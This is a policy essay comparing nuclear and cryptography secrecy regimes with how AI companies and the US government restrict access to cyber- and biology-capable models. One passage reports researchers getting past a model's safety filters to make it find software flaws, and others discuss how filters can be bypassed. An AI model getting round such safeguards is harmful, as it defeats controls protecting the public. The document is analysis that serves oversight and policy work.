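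Warren did not think the article would let readers build a bomb at home, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country get one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly banning it would seriously damage the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war, after which nobody would have any freedoms left. In a phrase that Mark and Scher quote, he feared information of "sufficient destruction potential to nullify the right to free speech". On 26 March he barred publication until a trial.

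The judge's strongest point is that a published secret cannot be recalled. His reasoning about probability is weaker, because a judge who considers mainly how bad a catastrophe would be can justify banning almost anything connected with a terrible weapon. Morland's use of open material also weakens his reasoning. If a journalist who knew little physics could work out the idea from such material, a government with a weapons laboratory could presumably do the same.

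The secret then began to come out elsewhere. A researcher working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Officials had declassified it by mistake. Warren kept the ban in place, and the magazine appealed. In late August a California computer programmer named Charles Hansen set out much of the same information in a letter to Senator Charles Percy and sent copies to newspapers. The *Press Connection*, a Madison daily, printed it on 16 September, three days after the appeal court heard the case. The government dropped its case the next day, and the magazine published Morland's article in its November issue. Because the case ended there, no higher court has ever ruled on whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional.

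Warren's ruling does not bind other judges. The government has reason to avoid another court test because it might lose. Mark and Scher point out that prosecutors in a criminal trial may also have to reveal or confirm more secrets to prove that somebody disclosed one.

### What a company relies on

A company that restricts its own model relies on property, contract and the freedom to choose its customers. It owns the parameter files and controls the computers on which the model runs. Trade-secret law lets it sue an employee who steals the files, but not a rival who independently trains a model with the same capabilities. Its contracts bind only the customers who accept them, and its main sanction is closing a customer's account.

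In the United States, a business can usually refuse a customer without giving a reason. The Supreme Court recognised this freedom in *United States v. Colgate* in 1919, provided that the seller was not trying to create or maintain a monopoly. Civil rights law also forbids some refusals, such as those based on race, and competition law limits what rivals may agree to do. For example, Anthropic can turn away a security firm because it doubts the firm's honesty, but if Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to turn the firm away, they could face an antitrust suit.

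The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, so a user whom OpenAI rejects cannot sue it for censorship. The amendment may even protect the refusal. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that companies exercise editorial control when they choose training data, set a model's aims and shape its guardrails. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about how social media platforms select and arrange users' posts. If he is right, a law forcing a company to sell its unfiltered model to everyone would face a constitutional challenge. His argument fits better when a company trains a model to avoid insults, since it is arguably expressing a view about how people should talk. It fits less well when a company sells exploit-writing tools only to banks and software makers, which seems to be a way of managing risk.

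A company needs less legal justification than a state because its refusal usually restricts people less. Morland could not escape the injunction by declining to sign a contract, but a security engineer whom Anthropic rejects can still try another company's model, look for the flaw by hand and publish what she finds. This defence is weaker if only one or two companies offer the capability she needs, and moral arguments about company power start from that situation. It does not apply when the state orders the refusal, as in the export directive of June 2026, because officials need a basis in public law to give that order.

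Private people restricted nuclear knowledge before the state did. In February 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard began asking colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to hold back their results on nuclear fission. The plan failed that year, partly because it was difficult to communicate with Frédéric Joliot's group in France and partly because American scientists disagreed among themselves. In April 1940 an American admiral, Harold Bowen, suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary. By June a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit was reviewing papers before publication. It sent sensitive ones to a few researchers and promised to publish them later with their original dates, so the authors would keep the credit.

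One of the papers scientists withheld showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and turned to heavy water, but they never obtained enough of it. Quist thinks their programme might have gone very differently if they had seen the American result. The physicists who withheld their work had no legal power over one another. They succeeded because few people were close to the discovery and most of them eventually agreed to keep quiet. AI companies that withhold a capability are in a similar position, except that they compete with one another and stand to earn money from releasing it.

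### Whether a born-secret law for AI would be lawful

Congress could try to give the government the same automatic control over AI that it has over nuclear weapons data. A law might make all data on how to build models with certain dangerous skills secret from the moment it is created, whoever produced it. The law's chances in court would depend on whether the government applied it to research papers, model parameters or models' answers.

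Research papers have the strongest protection, because people write them to inform others. Mark and Scher, who favour classifying some AI research, accept that a ban on publication would be a classic prior restraint. The government would have to show that a paper would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. They noted in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI, whereas officials in 1979 could point to what bombs had already done. Mythos Preview's working exploits have since made the danger of some models easier to prove. But a paper on a training method would cause harm only after somebody read it, paid for the computing power, trained a model and used it in an attack. The government would have a stronger case for banning publication of an exploit for an unrepaired flaw in hospital software.

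Lawyers disagree about whether a model's parameters, usually called its weights, are speech at all. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights mainly instruct a machine, whereas programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. Mark and Scher agree, and expect courts to protect the algorithms that engineers write but not the trillions of numbers that training produces. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which the appeals court declined to protect in *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about encryption. An essay in Lawfare instead describes language models as a form of "pure speech", because people build them out of expression and use them to produce more of it. On that view, courts would apply strict scrutiny, so the government would have to prove a compelling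 interest and restrict no more speech than necessary.

Rozenshtein's account fits the model files better, since people don't read billions of numbers to learn what their author thinks. But people use language models to read, write and argue, and a judge could reasonably worry about letting the government decide which ones they may have. The Supreme Court has not settled the matter. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) concludes that the Court's past rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

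Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system that licenses weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. According to Mark and Scher, courts require a licensing scheme that restricts speech to have clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, and they require the government to justify each refusal. A born-secret law would fail these tests by design, because the secrecy would begin before any official had made a decision. The developer would be given no reasons that it could challenge and would have to ask for permission to publish.

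An ordinary licensing law would therefore be more likely to survive in court. Courts have often upheld restrictions on software based on what it does, even when they accepted that code can express ideas. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court also let the government ban training and advice for terrorist groups without proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think this reasoning could help regulators stop the release of a model that assists with biological weapons. A licence requirement for the weights of models that pass a set threshold in tests of attacking skill might survive on the same grounds.

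A model's answers raise a different difficulty, because it is unclear who is speaking. Barthold argues that this doesn't matter, since Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that an answer is not well understood as one human communicating with another. When ChatGPT names Paul as the best Beatle, neither the user nor anyone at OpenAI has to agree. The article accepts that the First Amendment may still limit some laws on AI. Mark and Scher treat the model as a tool through which the user speaks. On that view, a student's essay on computer worms would be protected speech even if a model wrote most of it. A court would probably treat a program that breaks into a bank differently, because its main purpose is to act rather than to communicate.

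A court challenge would also need someone with standing, the legal right to sue. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes the AI policy writer Dean Ball, who asked in June 2026 who outside the AI companies would have it. A company could challenge an order against its own model, but might prefer to stay on good terms with the officials who will review its next one. Its customers would lose access to the model, but they might have to persuade a judge that restricting the company had violated their own rights.

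### Whether it would work

Even a lawful born-secret rule would be hard to apply to AI. Someone writing about the design of an atomic bomb usually knows it, but a model's dangerous skills may become clear only in testing, as Anthropic's staff discovered while training Mythos Preview. If the law made models secret once they failed a test, an official would have to run the test and judge the result, which is close to ordinary classification. If it instead covered a subject, such as all data on finding software flaws automatically, it would criminalize writing bug reports and security textbooks. In 1946, Congress gave up on separating basic science from technical information, and the two are at least as hard to separate in AI.

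The government also started from a much stronger position with the bomb than it has with AI. The Manhattan Project had already brought most of the relevant work under military secrecy, and Quist observes that many leading scientists had grown used to it. Building a weapon also took uranium or plutonium, which the state could guard even if ideas leaked. AI research began in the open and continues in companies and universities in many countries. Mark and Scher accept that the physical barriers to AI are much lower than those to nuclear weapons. They see this as a reason for a robust classification scheme, because they think that without one it would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to check that people were keeping AI research secret. But the low barriers would also make the scheme harder to enforce.

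American secrecy law would do little about models from abroad. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that even sceptical observers rated close to leading public models (Stout, 2026, *Open Models, Closed Minds*). An American court could punish a company in California for publishing similar weights, but it could not recall the copies of K3 that people had already downloaded.

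A narrower law could still be useful while American models are ahead. Congress could require companies to protect the weights of the most capable models against theft and to get a licence before publishing them. The companies already keep those weights private for commercial reasons, so the law would change little in their daily business. It would matter most if a company went bankrupt and its creditors wanted to sell the weights, or if a new owner decided to publish them.

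## Choosing who gets access

A government or company with a clear right to restrict something still has to decide who may use it. The US government investigates people individually before showing them secrets. AI companies mostly approve whole organisations, relying on documents and promises, and often aim to decide within days or weeks.

### How a security clearance works

Before an engineer at a defence contractor can read secret reports, her employer must have a facility clearance. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the firm for one. Officials look at who owns and runs the firm. If foreigners hold a large stake, the firm may have to keep them away from its classified work.

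The engineer then completes Standard Form 86, a questionnaire of more than 100 pages. She lists ten years of homes and jobs, and answers questions about foreign contacts, debts, arrests and drug use. Deliberately lying on the form is a crime. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most federal background investigations, compares her answers with police, credit and other records. If she needs a Top Secret clearance, investigators also interview her and people who know her, such as neighbours and former colleagues.

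A government adjudicator reads the results and decides. Since 2017, adjudicators have used the same 13 guidelines, which list the facts that count against an applicant and the circumstances that may excuse those facts. For example, heavy debts count against the engineer because someone could use them to pressure her, but they count less if an illness caused them and she is now repaying them. Because the guidelines are published, she can see where her application is weak and gather evidence in advance. Adjudicators must settle any remaining doubt in favour of national security, whereas officials in doubt about classifying a document must leave it unclassified.

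The clearance process is slow. In early 2025 a Top Secret case took about eight months on average, compared with a government goal of 114 days. The process also covers many people. In October 2019 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence counted about 4.2 million people eligible to see classified information.

Even with a clearance, the engineer must satisfy the need-to-know rule. The person who holds a document decides whether she needs to see it, and that person is usually not the one who judged her character. Automated checks look for new arrests or money trouble. All of these precautions can fail. Edward Snowden, the contractor who gave journalists a large collection of National Security Agency documents in 2013, had a Top Secret clearance. His job as a systems administrator gave him access to far more than he needed to read.

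### Nuclear access permits

Most people with clearances are doing the government's work. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission needed a way to give access to firms working for themselves. Congress wanted a private nuclear industry, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed companies to own reactors under licence. But much of what a company needed to know to build one was still Restricted Data.

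From 1955 the Commission issued access permits to such firms. An applicant described its business and the kinds of data it wanted. For Confidential data, it only had to show a potential use in its business, trade or profession, but for Secret data it had to show a need. An electricity company could therefore read a good deal before deciding whether to build a reactor.

The Commission also vetted the employees who would read the data. Confidential material required an L clearance, for which officials mainly searched government files, while Secret material required a Q clearance, which involved a full background investigation. The firm paid for the clearances and for copies of documents. The Commission did not guarantee that the information was accurate. Permits covered civilian uses of atomic energy, not the design of weapons. Companies organised under foreign law could not apply.

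Today's AI programmes closely resemble these permits. In both, a private firm explains its business, accepts security duties, gets more access if it can show a greater need, and uses that access for its own purposes. However, the Commission worked under an Act of Congress and published its conditions as federal regulations, so a rejected firm could at least compare its application with a legal standard. Anthropic and OpenAI set their own conditions and can change them at any time.

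### Project Glasswing

Anthropic chose the first members of Project Glasswing itself. Its *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners besides the company: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; and Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, not named there, also got Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Beyond those credits, the model cost $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens.

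On 2 June 2026, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, whose first members had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the new members were based in more than 15 countries, and that many worked in industries with few members until then, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Many others were companies or nonprofits whose code a lot of organisations rely on. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model.

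The stated criterion was that a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion is sensible when a company can supervise only a few hundred members, because one repair in widely used code protects everyone who installs it. It also favours organisations whose code affects many people. A single hospital probably would not qualify, however badly an attack would hurt its patients, but the makers of a program used in thousands of hospitals might.

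Anthropic published much less about how it applied the criterion. In the announcement, it did not name the new partners, explain the estimate of 100 million, set out the security requirements or tell other organisations how to apply. The press identified some members. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access.

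Anthropic might have a good reason to withhold some members' names, since attackers who wanted the model could try to break into their accounts. That would not justify withholding how it chose members or how many organisations it turned down.

### The Cyber Verification Program

Organisations outside Glasswing could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which at first had a single level of access. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email sent to one applicant on 2 September 2026, shows that this level allowed basic penetration tests (authorised mock attacks on a system) and work on bug bounties (rewards that software makers pay for reports of flaws). The approval covered only one account and the uses the applicant had described. Anthropic continued to block work on ransomware, mass theft of data and the servers that attackers use to control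 infected machines.

Anthropic replaced this arrangement on 6 October with three new tiers. According to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), all three include its most capable models, among them Mythos 5.1. The tiers differ in the kind of work that the filters allow.

| Tier | Work covered | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that suspected flaws are real | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
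| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand |
| Specialized Access | Authorised mock attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

In October Anthropic aimed to answer all applicants within seven business days, and by December it had shortened the target for Defense Access to two business days. An organisation seeking that tier must verify its identity and describe its work. It must also confirm that staff log in with more than a password and that, at least every seven days, they replace the digital keys their programs use.

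Red Team Access requires more proof. A company's own testing team needs evidence of an established security programme, such as a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year, and of the testers' skill, such as professional certificates or published research. A firm that tests other companies' systems can qualify with one public credential, such as recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm with no such credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a client reference or similar document from the past 12 months.

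These requirements are specific enough for a firm to know what to collect, but the firm itself confirms that it has run background checks on its staff. Anthropic does not interview their neighbours, as a government investigator might for a security clearance. This makes approval much faster than a clearance, but it also means a careless or dishonest employer can let in someone whom a government investigator might have caught.

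Once Anthropic has approved an organisation, one of its administrators chooses the individual users. In the two higher tiers, these users must come from the team named in the application. An organisation that exceeds its user limit loses access in all its workspaces (separate areas of its account) until it removes the extra people. Anthropic advises customers to give each group the lowest tier that suits its work and to give most employees no tier. The arrangement resembles the need-to-know rule, except that the customer decides what access each person needs.

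Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Glasswing members move into this tier without new approval for current models. Other operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, usually do not qualify because they can defend their own networks with Defense Access.

The October version of Anthropic's rules also gave reasons why it might refuse an organisation. The company considers whether the work is defensive, whether it can confirm who the applicant is, and whether somebody could divert the model's abilities or compel the applicant to hand over access. It is more cautious with firms that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or police forces. An Indian testing firm with large police contracts can tell from this that its location and clients both matter, but not how much, because Anthropic does not publish a list of countries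 or say how it weighs the factors.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

In April, OpenAI planned to give initial access to hundreds of security teams and thousands of individuals, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), while Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations. However, the two companies were restricting different models.

OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes three levels of access to GPT-5.5, a model that preceded GPT-6 Astra. Ordinary users got the standard safeguards. Verified defenders got more precise safeguards, which let them analyse malware and check whether repairs worked. A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a separate version for penetration tests and other specialised work. Neither approval for the second level nor a large contract was enough to get access to the third.

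The levels gave different results for the same request. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks for a working exploit for a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. With default access, OpenAI might flag the chat as a possible cybersecurity risk and suggest that the user apply for Trusted Access. Or the model might refuse and offer something safer, such as a program that checks whether a website runs a vulnerable version of React.

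A company applying to OpenAI for access must describe itself and its planned work, then pass a government ID check. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen the wider cybersecurity field. A security company with thousands of clients can easily show that it meets the last criterion, while a school's only network administrator would find it harder, even if he needed access more.

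The contract terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Cyber* put most of the risk on the customer. The customer promises that its answers are true and must report any material change. It may give access only to employees with a valid need, which is close to the government's need-to-know rule. It is responsible for everything those employees do with that access. If misuse through its account leads to a claim against OpenAI, the customer pays, and the usual limits on its liability do not apply. OpenAI may suspend the customer at its sole discretion, without a refund.

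By default, customers in Trusted Access cannot opt out of OpenAI's retention of their data. Anthropic's stated rule is stricter. It requires everyone in its programme to accept retention for safety monitoring, though some customers with existing exemptions may keep them. The default retention period for its Mythos models is thirty days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Both companies therefore have records to examine if they suspect misuse. These records can help them cut off a dishonest user, but that may come too late if the user needed only one working exploit.

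Government users have separate terms with OpenAI. They may use the model to defend an approved government mission or protected infrastructure, but may not use it for offensive operations. A contractor that gets access for government work may not use the model to protect its own offices.

### Biology programmes and DNA orders

The companies run similar programmes for biology, which are harder for people outside institutions to join. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers the company's mainline models to vetted organisations for work such as vaccine development, public health and supervised teaching. An applicant must show that the research fits its institution's mission. OpenAI also asks the applicant to confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against disloyal insiders, and a named person who watches for them. A member must tell OpenAI within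 24 hours if it suspects unauthorised access or misuse.

Large laboratories already have people who can do these jobs, but a two-person start-up may have to create the roles. OpenAI also has an older scheme for selected institutions that already have contracts with it. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* explains that approved researchers receive more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but that the company still blocks help with weapons.

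OpenAI keeps its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, behind a separate application. On 29 May 2026 it launched Rosalind Biodefense to sponsor access for vetted outside developers who build tools against pandemics and other biological threats (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*). OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues that advanced AI should give defenders a real advantage, and that this requires giving vetted partners access.

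Anthropic was slower to open its strongest models to biologists. For much of the summer, legitimate cancer researchers could use its best public model to write code but not to design drugs. In late August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said that biology and chemistry researchers would have to use its weaker Opus models for now, because its public Fable models blocked professional biology and drug development. The company had just enrolled the first participants in an access programme it was developing with the US government. By the time it released Mythos 5.2, scientists could apply for access through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

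Companies that make DNA from genetic sequences sent by researchers have been checking customers for much longer. The US Department of Health and Human Services published guidance for these companies in 2010 and revised it in 2023. The companies compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and toxins, and check that the customer is genuine and has a legitimate use for the material. If an order is worrying and the customer cannot explain it, the guidance advises the company to contact the FBI.

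The guidance gives companies a common standard that outsiders can test. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested it in 2023, with the FBI's knowledge, by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers, 36 of which shipped them. The guidance is voluntary, and a customer rejected by one provider can try another. AI access programmes have the same weakness wherever several companies sell similar models.

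Private groups have started to write comparable advice for AI. Carter and Butchello (2026) set out an approach in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. With a shared standard, applicants would not have to prove the same facts to each company in a different format, and it would be easier to notice when a company admits someone it should not.

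### One model, several sets of filters

A company does not have to train a new model for each group of users. Anthropic's public Fable 5.2 and restricted Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as were June's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The misuse filters apply each account's rules, and the company can block a forbidden request or pass it to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Fable 5 passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model.

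Filters are easy to adjust for a new customer, but the dangerous skill is still in the model, and users may get past the filters. Digit.fyi reported that, according to Anthropic, the government restricted the company's models in June after Amazon researchers found a technique that got past Fable 5's safeguards and led the model to identify software flaws. Filters also block legitimate work, and both companies warn approved users to expect this.

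Another method is to give users the model's results without letting them prompt it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes this approach in Claude Security, a service that uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's own code. The customer gets a list of flaws with suggested repairs but cannot ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic is helping security firms build Mythos 5 into their products on the same principle. This is safer than direct access, but an attacker who gets hold of the code can still learn something from the list of flaws.

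Researchers are also trying to separate dangerous skills inside the model. In December 2025, Igor Shilov and colleagues described a training method that reserves some of a model's parameters for a chosen subject. They trained a small model on English Wikipedia and let articles labelled as biology change only the reserved parameters. They then set those parameters to zero, which removed much of the model's knowledge of biology and left most of its other knowledge intact. Restoring the biology knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did with an older removal method.

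A company could in principle give the complete model to approved biologists and the reduced one to everyone else. Even a user who got past every filter on the reduced model would then find little dangerous knowledge in it. But Shilov and colleagues worked with models far smaller than commercial ones, and software skills may be harder to separate out than biology knowledge. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's strength in cybersecurity to its general ability to understand and change complex software, so removing the parameters it uses to find flaws could easily make it worse at programming.

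### The selection systems compared

| System | Published criteria | Applicant's burden | Time | Nationality | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret clearance | 13 detailed guidelines | A sponsor, a long questionnaire and an investigation | About eight months in early 2025 | US citizens, with rare exceptions | Anyone whose job does not require secrets |
| Nuclear access permit | Federal regulations | A business reason, staff clearances and fees | Depended largely on the clearances | No companies organised under foreign law | Firms with no use for civilian nuclear data |
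| Project Glasswing | A general test of how much harm an attack could do | Security requirements, not published | No published target | Members in more than 15 countries | Most small organisations |
| Cyber Verification Program | Detailed evidence for each tier, broad grounds for refusal | From an ID check to proof of past testing | From two days to no target | No citizenship rule, but the applicant's legal environment counts | Individuals who do offensive testing |
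| Trusted Access for Cyber | Broad factors | An ID check, business details and an account of the work | No published target | No citizenship rule, but no help for sanctioned entities | Firms that want to sell access to others |
| OpenAI's biology research access | Approved uses and broad requirements | An institution and controls on its staff | No published target | No published rule | Researchers without an institution |

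The government asks far more of each person than a company does, and it explains in more detail how it will judge them. People who apply to a company get an answer sooner and can often apply without a sponsor, but they may have to guess what would change the result.

### Who is left out

Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members. Even if only 200,000 needed the tools, Glasswing reached one in a thousand of them. The Cyber Verification Program has since opened a much wider route to access, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI states on its application pages how many people it has admitted or rejected. Outsiders can therefore read the rules on who is excluded but can't tell how many people they affect.

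Small organisations often have no security staff who could apply for access. A dentist's surgery or a village water supplier will usually depend on an outside firm, so it matters whether that firm may use the models for clients. Anthropic allows this if the firm gets a separate approval for each service, which takes about a week, and if the firm's own staff review the work before the client receives it. It does not yet approve products in which a client can give the model instructions. OpenAI's rules for GPT-5.5 let a tester work on someone else's system with explicit permission, but do not let the tester share access with clients or build the model into a product.

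In the spring, Mythos Preview could find flaws in open-source code, but most maintainers could not use it. Some had help from Glasswing members such as the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. In August it added a fund of $35 million in credits. The first grants were to be few and large, so a lone maintainer of an obscure library would benefit only if a recipient chose to work on that library. She can now apply for Defense Access herself, but she needs a paid plan, and on the cheapest one she pays separately for Mythos. Its price has fallen since April, from $25 to $8 per million input tokens and from $125 to $40 per million output tokens.

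Independent researchers have gained access to the stronger models but lost permission for some of their work. The old single level included basic penetration testing. The new tiers place that work under Red Team Access, which individuals cannot join, although existing members keep their old terms for the older models. A freelance tester could set up a company and qualify with a recent CVE credit in its name, but she would still have to meet the same security conditions as a large firm. Without such a credential, she would need to wait a year and find a second certified tester.

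This rule excludes some skilled and honest people, since individuals working alone find many flaws. Anthropic can reasonably answer that it is much harder to check who authorised a freelancer's mock attack than a bank's. It could exclude fewer of them by letting an established bug bounty scheme or open-source foundation vouch for individuals, as government agencies sponsor people for security clearances.

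Foreign public agencies depend on decisions made in the United States for their access. Ten days after the press reported that ENISA and NATO had joined Glasswing, the June export directive shut foreign nationals out of Anthropic's newest models. When Mythos 5 returned on 26 June, it went to US organisations that the government had approved. Other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, had to wait while Anthropic negotiated with officials. In October the company was still working with the government to make more US and foreign organisations eligible.

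Before governments share classified information, they usually sign an agreement that sets out how each side will protect it and gives both a channel for complaints. A European agency that joins a company's programme has a customer contract instead. ENISA helps protect networks across the European Union, so its access affects far more people than an ordinary customer's. The EU would be safer if it negotiated that access with both Anthropic and the US government before an attack, including what happens if either wants to end it.

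## Dividing the decision between company and government

US officials now help AI companies choose who may use some of their restricted models, under rules the government has mostly kept secret. In the early 1980s, officials and academics tried to share a similar decision about mathematics papers. That scheme's rules were public, and anyone could refuse to take part.

### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

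The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign governments' codes and protects American ones. In the mid-1970s, academics began publishing strong new encryption methods. The agency worried that other governments would adopt codes it could not break, or would learn that their existing codes were weak. It also kept its own cipher machines in use for decades, and a paper on newer designs might shorten their useful lives.

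*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) traces the open quarrel to 1977, when the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers was planning a symposium on the new cryptographic methods. Joseph Meyer, a member, wrote to warn that the speakers might be prosecuted under arms export law. He gave only his home address, but he worked for the NSA. The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, later denied that it had tried to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. The institute went ahead with the symposium, where some professors presented their graduate students' papers so that their universities would defend the work if the government sued.

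Officials also had more direct ways to apply pressure. In 1978 the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, without giving reasons, an end date or any route of appeal. It withdrew the order within months, after protests. In 1980 Inman wrote to the National Science Foundation, which pays for much American basic research, about proposals from the cryptographers Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest. He warned that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that the two men talk to the NSA about funding. The foundation funded both projects itself, but Adleman had to agree to hold back for up to 60 days any results that might need classification, while officials decided whether to classify them.

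Inman at first wanted compulsory review of papers, according to *Regulating Contested Reality* in Technology's Stories. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. Its members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's top lawyer. The group considered and rejected a compulsory system, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. It had not sought security clearances, so it could not see the NSA's evidence.

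Under the scheme the group recommended, a professor with a new cipher would send her paper to a journal and a copy to the NSA at the same time. The agency would promptly return its copy with a list of any cuts, changes or delays it wanted, and explain them as far as it could. If she disagreed, she could ask five people to review the agency's advice. The NSA's director would choose two of them and the President's science adviser the other three. She and the journal could still publish the paper, whatever the reviewers concluded.

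Davida was the only member of the group to vote against this. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge directly applicable to working systems, and that a voluntary scheme might lead to a compulsory one. The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research* reported that a National Science Foundation advisory committee also opposed the scheme as a serious threat to the foundation's mission.

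Researchers had submitted about 46 papers by 1982, by Wallerstein's count, though Technology's Stories gives 25. The NSA thought two of the 46 affected national security, and it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. It still disliked the arrangement because the journal and the agency read papers at the same time, so a "blockbuster" paper might slip through.

The review stayed voluntary, but Davida's fear of compulsion partly came true through export law. In the 1990s the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, that he needed a licence to publish the source code of an encryption program, a requirement he challenged in the *Bernstein* case.

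Wallerstein doubted that the scheme would transfer easily to other sciences. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and one government agency that understood the subject thoroughly. Frontier AI also has few developers and few major releases, so officials could plausibly review each release. But a professor who waited a month for the NSA's comments lost little, while an AI company that delays a launch by a month may lose customers to a rival.

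### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to set up a review process for models with advanced cyber capabilities.

A company that is training a model it expects to be very good at finding software flaws can ask the government whether the model counts as a covered frontier model. Officials run their classified tests, and the director of the NSA then decides after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Officials share their assessment with the company "as appropriate", but the order does not require them to reveal the threshold.

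If the model is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The order calls for protecting the company's secrets during this period. The company and the government choose the trusted partners together, which is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure.

According to its closing text, Section 3 does not authorise any compulsory licensing, "preclearance" or permit requirement for AI models. The order also creates no right enforceable against the government, so an organisation left off the list cannot use the order to sue for a place.

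Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order's 30 days come before release to trusted partners, although many news stories described them as a wait before public release. The order sets no deadline for public release, so a company and the government could agree to keep a model among trusted partners indefinitely. It also does not define a trusted partner, so a regional hospital chain that wanted early access could not tell from the order what it had to prove. Another section does call for officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate.

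The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the order provides no new money and that a major developer could decline to take part. It also warns that attackers might target the model details that the government collects. Because the threshold covers only cyber skills, a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside section 3.

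### The June letter to Anthropic

Ten days after the President signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different law to restrict two of Anthropic's models. The company received an is-informed letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described it as an order to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. According to the company, the letter gave no specific details of the government's security concern.

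Americans were still allowed to use both models, but Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were American, since an email address and a payment card do not show citizenship. Within hours it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

A company that runs a restricted-access programme can prepare for such an order by recording each approved user's citizenship and residence. This is feasible for a few hundred vetted organisations but much harder for a public product like Fable 5, which Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

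The Commerce Department had regularly used is-informed letters to stop American firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world and a product that had not needed a licence before.

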